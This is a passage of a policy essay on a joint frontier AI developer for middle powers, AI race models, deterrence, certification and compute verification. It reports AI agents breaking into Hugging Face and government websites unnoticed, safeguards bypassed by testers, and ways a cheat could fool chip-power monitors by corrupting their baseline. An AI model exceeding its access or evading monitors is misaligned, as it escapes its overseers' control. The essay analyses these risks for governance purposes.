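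A model's final training run uses a small part of the computing power a frontier developer needs. The developer also needs computing power for experiments, for further training after the main run, and for the AI agents that write much of its code. Reports of Chinese models trained for a few million dollars are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a frontier laboratory.

Leicht admits the figures may be well off, but two can be checked. The chips and their data centres would draw five to six gigawatts. Nvidia's chief executive said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, so these would cost $250–360 billion. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, so $25 billion would cover about twenty months at that scale. The $80 billion for political opposition is much more of a guess.

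Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the likeliest founders, and that Japan, Britain and South Korea might join later. Suppose they divided $125 billion a year in proportion to their 2025 GDP:

| Member | Yearly cost with three members | Yearly cost with six members |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | $105 billion | $74 billion |
| **Canada** | $11 billion | $8 billion |
| **Australia** | $9 billion | $6 billion |
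| **Japan** | – | $15 billion |
| **Britain** | – | $14 billion |
| **South Korea** | – | $7 billion |

Each member of a joint AI developer would pay about 0.5% of GDP a year in a group of three, or about 0.35% in a group of six. For comparison, NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of GDP, and Germany created a €500 billion infrastructure fund that year, to be spent over twelve years. Rich democracies could therefore afford a joint developer if they treated it as a matter of national security.

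Middle powers' current AI budgets are far too small. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in EU and national funding. In a three-member coalition, the EU's share would be roughly €360 billion over four years, 36 times that amount. The yearly cost would equal nearly half the EU's annual budget, so most of the money would have to come from national treasuries or new borrowing. Canada's 2024 programme for AI computing was worth about US$1.5 billion over five years, much less than one year of its share. South Korea is closer, with a 100-trillion-won growth fund (about US$70 billion) that is more than twice its four-year share but also supports other industries.

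Leicht told Reed (2026) in a June interview that he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it near $600 billion by December. Construction delays are also expensive. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the centre's life. Speed matters more in this model than energy prices or tax incentives, so quick permits and grid connections may be the most useful thing a host country can offer.

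Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They think middle powers could probably train frontier models within a few years by coordinating the computing power they have, plan or could soon obtain, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. But seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would hold less than a quarter of Leicht's 3 million, and the first should open only around mid-2028. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of them may now work for American companies, however, so middle powers might still need to recruit them.

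Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay for the project, because it has no clear business case and both voters and Washington could wreck it. He would rather see allies secure a place in the American supply chain. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj warns that setting the price at $500 billion could become an argument for doing nothing.

A cheaper plan would have middle powers share an open model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends this to keep the market for models competitive. Leicht answers that such a model would not help if Washington cut off access to frontier models, and would be unnecessary otherwise. But it could help in cases between these two, such as a short interruption. In June the best models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and a decent substitute would have been enough for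 many hospitals and banks. Chinese open-weight models are already available as free substitutes, so a shared model would be worth most to governments that refuse to rely on them.

### What could break up a coalition

National rivalry could weaken a coalition before Washington acted. Brookings describes EU members competing over where to put data centres, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. It contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet, a product and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project with a standards association and little capital. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A joint AI developer would have to absorb or bypass national champions such as Mistral, and their governments would resist this.

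A joint developer could also serve as the main customer for the gigafactories. The European think tank interface points out that large AI data centres usually depend on a frontier developer for this role, and that Europe has too few such developers.

Dependence on American chips is harder to remove. Noetra, a new Japanese venture developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The joint developer would need more than a hundred times as many, and the US government could refuse the export licence. Nvidia would probably lobby for the sale because it wants more customers. The joint developer would also need American coding agents until it had built its own, and the companies that make them or the US government could cut off access.

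The members would also disagree about China. More than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went there in 2024, so Seoul has far more to lose from an openly anti-Chinese coalition than Canada does. A government cannot fully follow both Forethought's plan, which requires allies to help America win, and Tran's, which requires brokers to stay useful to both sides. Washington may not accept neutrality anyway. Brookings notes that the State Department objected to "duplicative initiatives" in its August draft letter to 35 governments without naming China, so the objection could also apply to a coalition of allies.

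Leicht expects that Washington might retaliate outside AI by imposing tariffs, stopping intelligence sharing or reducing its help to Ukraine. It could also offer individual members a better deal. If Japan and Britain left the six-member coalition in exchange for guaranteed access to American models, the EU's yearly bill would rise from $74 billion to $97 billion, which might persuade others to leave. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money at the start, in a form they cannot withdraw. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, but Leicht considers Britain one of the members Washington could most easily win over.

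In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a Straits Times column on the November summit in Shenzhen, Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The countries with the most reason to build an alternative are often the most exposed to pressure while they build it.

### When a threat to withhold supplies is credible

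Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" to protect the joint developer. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the project's members would restrict supplies of lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory chips that American AI companies need. Brookings advises against using supplies as pressure because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

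A threat is credible only if the government making it would lose less by carrying it out than by giving in. If losing American chips would cost Europe €30 billion and a full embargo on its own exports would cost it €80 billion, Washington would have little reason to believe that Europe would impose the embargo. A threat to delay new export deliveries, at a cost of €10 billion, would be more believable, but it would work only if the delay hurt the United States more than continuing to sell Europe the chips. Small, reversible steps in support of a modest demand therefore make better threats than an embargo.

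| Supply | Where a threat is credible | Where it would hurt its maker more |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaking machines and materials** | Several suppliers slow new orders after Washington blocks chips for their joint project | One country imposes an embargo and customers develop substitutes |
| **High-bandwidth memory**, which feeds data to AI processors | South Korea gives coalition orders priority while supplies are short | South Korea stops all sales, loses its best customers and strains a military alliance |
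| **Public contracts** | Governments refuse new contracts without a guarantee of continued service | They cancel a service that hospitals cannot replace |
| **Sites and power for data centres** | A host demands reserved capacity before it grants a permit | It cuts power to a finished site and frightens other investors |

China has shown that a supply threat can win concessions from Washington. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened 100% tariffs. Within weeks Beijing suspended the new controls for a year, while Washington suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. But China does not rely on American troops for its defence, as Japan and South Korea do, and it can accept large losses without having to persuade a coalition.

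Supply threats also work less well against customers that have time to develop other suppliers, as South Korea did after Japan's 2019 controls on chip chemicals. American companies would have the same incentive after any European or Japanese embargo, and more money to act on it. Control of a chokepoint may therefore protect a middle power best while both sides expect supplies to continue. Its government can prepare the licences and agree on a response with partners in private, so that Washington knows how much a cut-off would hurt the United States before ordering one.

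## Whether concentrated control makes AI safer

A frontier AI developer run jointly by middle powers would protect them if the United States cut off their access to American AI, but it would also add another competitor to the race. Many people who worry about catastrophic accidents think the race already has too many competitors. If they are right, the independence that middle powers want would make everyone, including the middle powers, less safe.

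### The case for fewer developers

Inspectors can watch three laboratories more closely than thirty. A government with forty qualified engineers could send thirteen to each of three laboratories, but only one to each of thirty. A developer with few rivals can also spend another month testing a model before release, because it is less likely to lose customers to a competitor. And criminals have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from when few organisations hold it.

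The argument about theft assumes that the few holders are secure. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". A single careless laboratory can undo the precautions of all the others, so reducing the number of laboratories from ten to three helps only if the remaining three are all careful.

All these arguments are about the number of developers, not the number of governments that write the rules. Five laboratories under one government can still race each other, and a single standard that thirty governments agreed on could bind all five.

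### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about competitive pressure mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

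A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

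**se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)**

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. Each of the five has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being careless. Halving the enmity (e) lowers the risk to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

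The effect of extra teams also depends on what the teams know and on how much skill matters. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low μ means that cutting corners does. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when e = 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
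| **Only its own** | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capability than when they know something about it. When teams know everyone's capability, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the second team, and adding teams makes a narrow lead more likely. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. Adding teams can then lower the risk if capability matters enough to winning, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

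Armstrong and colleagues think merging teams usually improves safety, and that trust, shared technology and joint projects can reduce enmity. A joint developer that replaced several national projects would therefore be safer than one that competed alongside them.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the harm that losing teams can do, even though developers that come second still release their AI systems. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A clear leader might therefore behave more carefully while its followers take more risks. However, these people were playing a game, whereas a real company that falls behind must also satisfy employees, insurers and regulators.

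### The chance that at least one developer fails

A simpler argument for having few developers does not depend on a race. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With p = 2%, three developers give 5.9% and ten give 18.3%.

The formula assumes that p stays the same when n changes. If competition among ten developers doubled each one's risk to 4%, the total risk would be 33.5%. But a sole developer might become complacent with no rival to expose its mistakes. If its risk rose above 5.9%, it would be more dangerous than three developers at 2% each.

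Merging developers does not necessarily reduce the number of dangerous experiments either. Suppose each developer's 2% comes from twenty experiments with a 0.1% risk each. If three developers merge and the new company runs all sixty, the risk is still about 5.8%. The merger makes people safer only if the company runs fewer experiments or takes more care over each one.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because developers use similar methods, train on similar data and buy chips from the same suppliers. If three developers always failed together, the chance of any disaster would be 2% instead of 5.9%, but the chance of all three failing would rise from 0.0008% to 2%. Correlated failures are therefore preferable if a single failure anywhere would be fatal, but not if the surviving developers could keep hospitals and banks running.

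RAND, an American research institute, also considers futures in which AI incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains and information systems. One developer's failure could then bring down another developer's customers, so the number of companies would be a poor measure of the number of separate risks.

### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how p depends on n. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on improving its models. Moving faster raises its chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. Each laboratory gets the whole benefit of its own speed but considers only part of the danger it adds. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

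| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Two racing laboratories** | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three racing laboratories** | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five racing laboratories** | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three laboratories under a common limit** | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption from a forecasting group's worked example, so the comparison between rows matters more than the level. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common limit lowers the risk to about 4%. In this model, binding three rivals to one rule changes the risk far more than removing one of them.

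A single laboratory would choose the same slow pace as the common rule, because it has no rival and bears all the danger to its own business. This is a strong argument for concentration. But the laboratory would consider only its own losses, and people elsewhere who own no shares in it might want it to go even slower.

In theory, openness could also end the race. If every laboratory immediately published its findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would all slow to a common pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely, and their findings also reach rivals abroad, which the model does not include.

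Firms might slow down even without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose capabilities can outpace steadily improving safety. Both race if the resulting danger is low, but if it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the danger is high, only restraint is stable. Faster progress in safety also favours restraint.

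Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to reality on this point.

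*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a similar idea to two countries, which can each race or accept a moratorium. A country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Suppose that a catastrophe is worth 0, and that racing against a rival that has paused raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. The country's expected payoffs are then:

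- **Race:** 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (1 − W) = 0.88 − 0.2W
- **Pause:** 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − W) = 1 − 0.5W

Racing is worthwhile only if W is above 0.4. A country that could accept coming second would prefer to stop racing. Guaranteed access to the winner's models would make second place more tolerable, so there is also a safety argument for the guarantees that American allies have requested but not received.

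### The dangers of a single leader

When many organizations depend on one supplier, a single fault can disrupt all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in several countries. If most hospitals and banks ran the same AI model, a flaw in it could do similar damage, and they might have no substitute ready.

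Concentration also gives the leader power over other states. The June 2026 cut-off was a mild example. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They doubt that Russia would trust an American promise to use such a system peacefully. Allies would have somewhat more reason to trust it, but one president's promise does not reliably bind the next.

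The leading power can also write safety rules that suit its own companies, as Washington did when it exempted American firms from its new chip licences in November 2026. Washington had a security reason, since it can supervise its own companies better, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

Mistakes last longer when outsiders cannot find or correct them. Tests at a Soviet reactor in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Officials did not promptly fix the design or properly warn operators elsewhere, and the flaw contributed to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Secrecy did more harm than having few people in charge, but a single authority that controls the reactors, the research and the press can keep a secret more easily than several authorities can.

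Two outside testers, Amazon and Britain's AI Security Institute, each found ways around Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic had missed. Allowing only the developer and its own government to test a model would remove this check. The White House briefly asked for something close to that in September.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Leadership by a few companies does not always prevent accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI is one of a handful of developers at the frontier and has more money and staff for safety than a small newcomer would have.

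*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission around the middle of the year, and that it had not noticed. A government gains little from having few developers to watch if those developers do not know what their own agents are doing.

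However, the break-in does not show that having more developers would be safer. Ten companies running similar tests might have had several such accidents. Concentration also made the response easier, because European officials knew which company to question, and OpenAI could change its procedures for all its agents. If the agents had used an open-weight model running on rented computers, investigators might have struggled to find anyone responsible.

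It is harder to say whether competition made OpenAI less careful. If it did, a monopolist might have avoided the accident. But if OpenAI simply misjudged what its agents could do, a monopolist could have made the same mistake, and outside inspection would have been a better remedy than reducing competition.

### Deterrence among several powers

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for rival states to stop any one of them from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would work roughly as follows:

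1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, at first by spying and later, ideally, through agreed inspections.
2. It warns them not to cross certain lines. The main example is fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AIs design their successors.
3. If a rival goes ahead, the state sabotages the project, beginning with covert interference and moving up to cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.
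4. Each state expects its rivals to do this, so it avoids the most threatening projects.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. MAIM could therefore work even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

States would first have to see what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could let its rival win by missing a breakthrough, or start a needless conflict by mistaking a national cloud project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI rivalry carries these dangers with or without MAIM, and that inspections would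 reduce them. Their first point is right, but a doctrine that makes sabotage normal could also make a false alarm more likely to lead to an attack.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to forestall advanced AI, argues that the lines for when to attack are too unclear. AI takes over research gradually, so a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The paper also finds the plan circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to use that threat to obtain the inspections.

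Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a severe response, and nobody has taken down the grid. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a blackout, but an automated laboratory may look like an ordinary one from outside.

Sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy, and a state that expects to dominate the world may accept the delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it. It adds that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten only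 missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not prevent superintelligence but argue that it would still slow a bid for dominance and give states a reason to negotiate inspections. On that view, MAIM mainly gives states more time, which is much less than the stability its name suggests.

MAIM would also share power among very few states, since Japan or the EU is very unlikely to bomb a data centre in Texas. MIRI suggests setting the red lines earlier, when states make advanced chips or build very large data centres, because outsiders can observe these activities more easily. That would give the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan a larger role, because they could withhold equipment, materials or chips instead of attacking.

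Many more countries can build resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A country whose hospitals and power grid can survive an AI-driven attack has less reason to strike first out of fear. Even a small state can prepare backups, although they would not protect it from every weapon Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind.

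### Governments or companies

These theories mostly treat either states or laboratories as the players. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that middle powers are competing for influence that private firms have already taken. Newman notes that Nvidia's market value lies between the annual GDPs of Japan and Germany, but the comparison is misleading because market value reflects profits expected over many years, GDP measures one year's output, and neither measures power to make rules.

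The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is better evidence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Görgen objects that it assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, and concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so six American firms could write practices that regulators elsewhere copy.

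The American government lets these companies write many of the rules, but it still has power over them, as its June order against Anthropic showed. It also needs their help because, as Segal points out, they hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do.

Most other governments have much less control. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, quotes Guterres's warning in September of an "extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals. This warning describes Kenya or Chile better than the United States. In either case, an agreement only among governments would miss part of the problem, because the people who decide whether to run a dangerous test work for companies.

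### The companies' calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to pace the frontier, that is, to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mostly protect the leading companies' profits.

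A laboratory that feared a catastrophe would have good reason to ask for a common rule instead of slowing down alone. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories adopts the common pace alone, its rivals cut the share of computing they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring. But a laboratory that wanted to protect its lead might ask for the same rule, since slowing everyone equally leaves the leader in front. Public calls for a rule are therefore not enough to establish which motive a laboratory has.

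Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly resembles an agreement to restrict output, which the law normally forbids. Customers would wait longer for better AI systems, and newcomers might have to meet standards written by their competitors. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. American guidance allows authorities to weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan would treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

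Governments could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit in law, because companies that obey a public rule are not conspiring. An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so a worldwide limit would need the agreement of at least the United States and China. It would also need verification, because a laboratory that secretly broke the limit would gain a lead. Middle powers would have their own reason to support the limit, because slower progress at the frontier would make their substitutes more competitive, provided the limit did not also hold back developers that were catching up.

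## What a multipolar arrangement would require

A common limit on frontier research would be among the hardest rules for rival powers to agree on, but an easier rule would need much of the same support. The parties must agree which models the rule covers and how much risk is too much. They need tests that give the same results in different countries, a duty to report accidents, a way to detect violations, and penalties for them. Members without frontier developers will also want guaranteed access to models and chips. Governments have already put some of these measures in place, mostly on a voluntary basis.

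### Scope and risk thresholds

Governments agree more on what AI rules should do than on which models the rules should cover. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms. Seventeen define the models they govern, but fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of the model and attach a number to it.

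The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Treaty proposals vary more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

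If an agreement used only a numerical threshold to define which models it covers, its scope would become outdated as training methods improved. The parties would therefore need a committee that could lower the threshold or add individual models based on their capabilities, as the European Commission already can within the EU.

Shared risk thresholds are further behind. Ministers promised at Seoul in 2024 to work on them, but governments have not yet agreed on any. A usable threshold would specify an ability, a test for it and a consequence for reaching it. For example, a developer might have to hold back a model if untrained people who use it complete twice as many steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure as people with a search engine. At present each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. A shared threshold could also be set at the wrong level. *Verifying International Agreements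 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a score is below some limit does not show that the limit keeps anyone safe.

### Tests and mutual recognition

The network of AI institutes has begun to compare test methods, but a government that wants an independent test has few testers to choose from. All the main specialised auditors that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies are in the United States and Britain. These auditors will soon have more work, because six American companies signed an accord with President Trump in September under which they will hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But a regulator in Tokyo or Brussels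 cannot count on seeing the auditors' reports.

Mutual recognition requires a good test and governments that trust each other's testers. Few governments have prepared for this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed public documents from 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

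Suppose that Japan, the EU and India had agreed to recognise each other's tests, which they have not, and that a Tokyo company wanted to sell a hospital assistant built on its own model:

1. The company gives Japan's testing body an auditable record of how it trained, tested and monitored the model. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* calls such records "governance passports".
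2. An accredited laboratory in Tokyo runs the agreed tests with fixed prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. It tests the model with its safeguards on, to see what a customer could do, and with them off, to see what a thief could do.
3. A European laboratory repeats a random tenth of the tests. If the scores differ by more than an agreed margin, the two laboratories look for the cause before Japan issues a certificate.
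4. The certificate names one version of the model, its permitted uses and its languages, in this case Japanese and English.
5. The EU accepts the results but still enforces its own copyright and privacy law. India accepts them too, and tests only what the certificate leaves out, such as the safeguards in Hindi.
6. A year later the company lets the assistant order medicines by itself. The certificate does not cover this, so the Tokyo laboratory tests the new ability.
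7. The assistant orders a dangerous dose in Pune. India stops its use at once on Indian soil and tells Tokyo and Brussels, which decide whether to suspend the certificate.

The company takes one full test instead of three. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects savings like this and easier access to foreign markets to attract firms to certification.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns of two common failures. A firm may display a certificate without meeting its requirements, or everyone may follow the scheme without achieving its purpose. In a serious European case of the first failure, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries. The implants carried a European safety mark based on a German body's certification. The inspectors announced their visits,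 and PIP hid the silicone before they came. A developer could likewise give the laboratory in step 2 a safer model than the one it sells. Unannounced tests of the product on sale would make this deception much riskier for the developer.

Regulators may also refuse to give up their own tests, from caution or to protect local firms. To prevent this, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, has testing bodies review one another and forbids countries to repeat the tests. But trust can take a long time to build. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but did not fully do so for ordinary human medicines until 2019. AI developers replace their models several times a year, so an AI agreement would have to recognise testing bodies and methods in advance so that regulators don't argue about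 each model.

### Incident notification

According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, only about a quarter of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses at home, and fewer than 30% have them for warning other countries or rehearsing a joint response. The OECD published a common format for incident reports in 2025, but it does not require anyone to submit reports. The US–China channel covers only those two governments.

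The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for AI. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation might affect them. States need not report reactor faults that pose no such risk. A similar duty for AI might apply when a developer loses control of an agent outside its own systems, or when someone steals the weights of a model above the risk threshold. The first report could be due within a day and contain only what defenders need.

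A state cannot report what its developers conceal, so the treaty would have to require each state to pass a law penalizing developers that fail to report incidents. Developers will also disclose less if each report leads to a lawsuit or bad press. In aviation, investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built it may take part. If American AI agents damaged a hospital network in Malaysia, the same rule would put Malaysian investigators in charge and let American investigators take part. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the UN's aviation and shipping agencies as bodies that already combine standards, incident investigation and compliance audits.

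Governments would also need to practise for emergencies. In April 2026 the World Health Organization simulated a disease outbreak with several countries to test whether information reached the right people. AI officials could do the same for an AI system's escape.

### What inspectors could find out

Inspectors have to check whether a developer has described its declared work accurately and whether it is also doing undeclared work. The second check is harder because inspectors may not know which building to visit.

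Chip records are the best place to start. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre because the chips pass through so few suppliers, including only three makers of the fast memory they need. The records would give a chip's location and owner but not what it computes, and they would miss many older chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

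Energy use and satellite images can reveal a large hidden data centre, because its chips turn the electricity they use into heat. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what an outsider could see. The figures in the last column are based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What shows outside | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
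|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 1 month |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 10 months |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Electricity records are also limited, because smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines draw nearly constant power day and night, as data centres do. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it. A treaty limit of 10²⁵ operations would therefore be very hard to police, since the smallest site that satellites reliably find could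 exceed it in a month.

**Data-centre inspections** could establish what known chips are doing. Inspectors would first watch the gates to stop anyone from adding or removing chips. As a precedent, American inspectors began watching the gate of a Soviet missile factory in 1988, while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

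A sensor on a processor's power cable might tell AI training from ordinary use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a sensor clamped to the power cable of a single Nvidia processor recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector was fitted only to permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the processor switched between permitted work and hidden training, the detector flagged all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

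The result is impressive but far from enough to support a treaty. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and his hypothetical cheat did not adapt to the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A cheat could also corrupt the initial recording used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson slipped 18 stretches of training into the 340 in that recording, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training. It still flagged undisguised training, so a simple check would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would have to control the chips closely while making the recording.

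Developers' documents include training logs, lists of data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. An inspector can rerun a small, randomly chosen part of the training from one saved copy and check whether it produces the next. The total computation recorded in the logs should also match what the developer's chips could have done in that period. If the logs account for only 70% of that capacity, the developer has to explain the rest.

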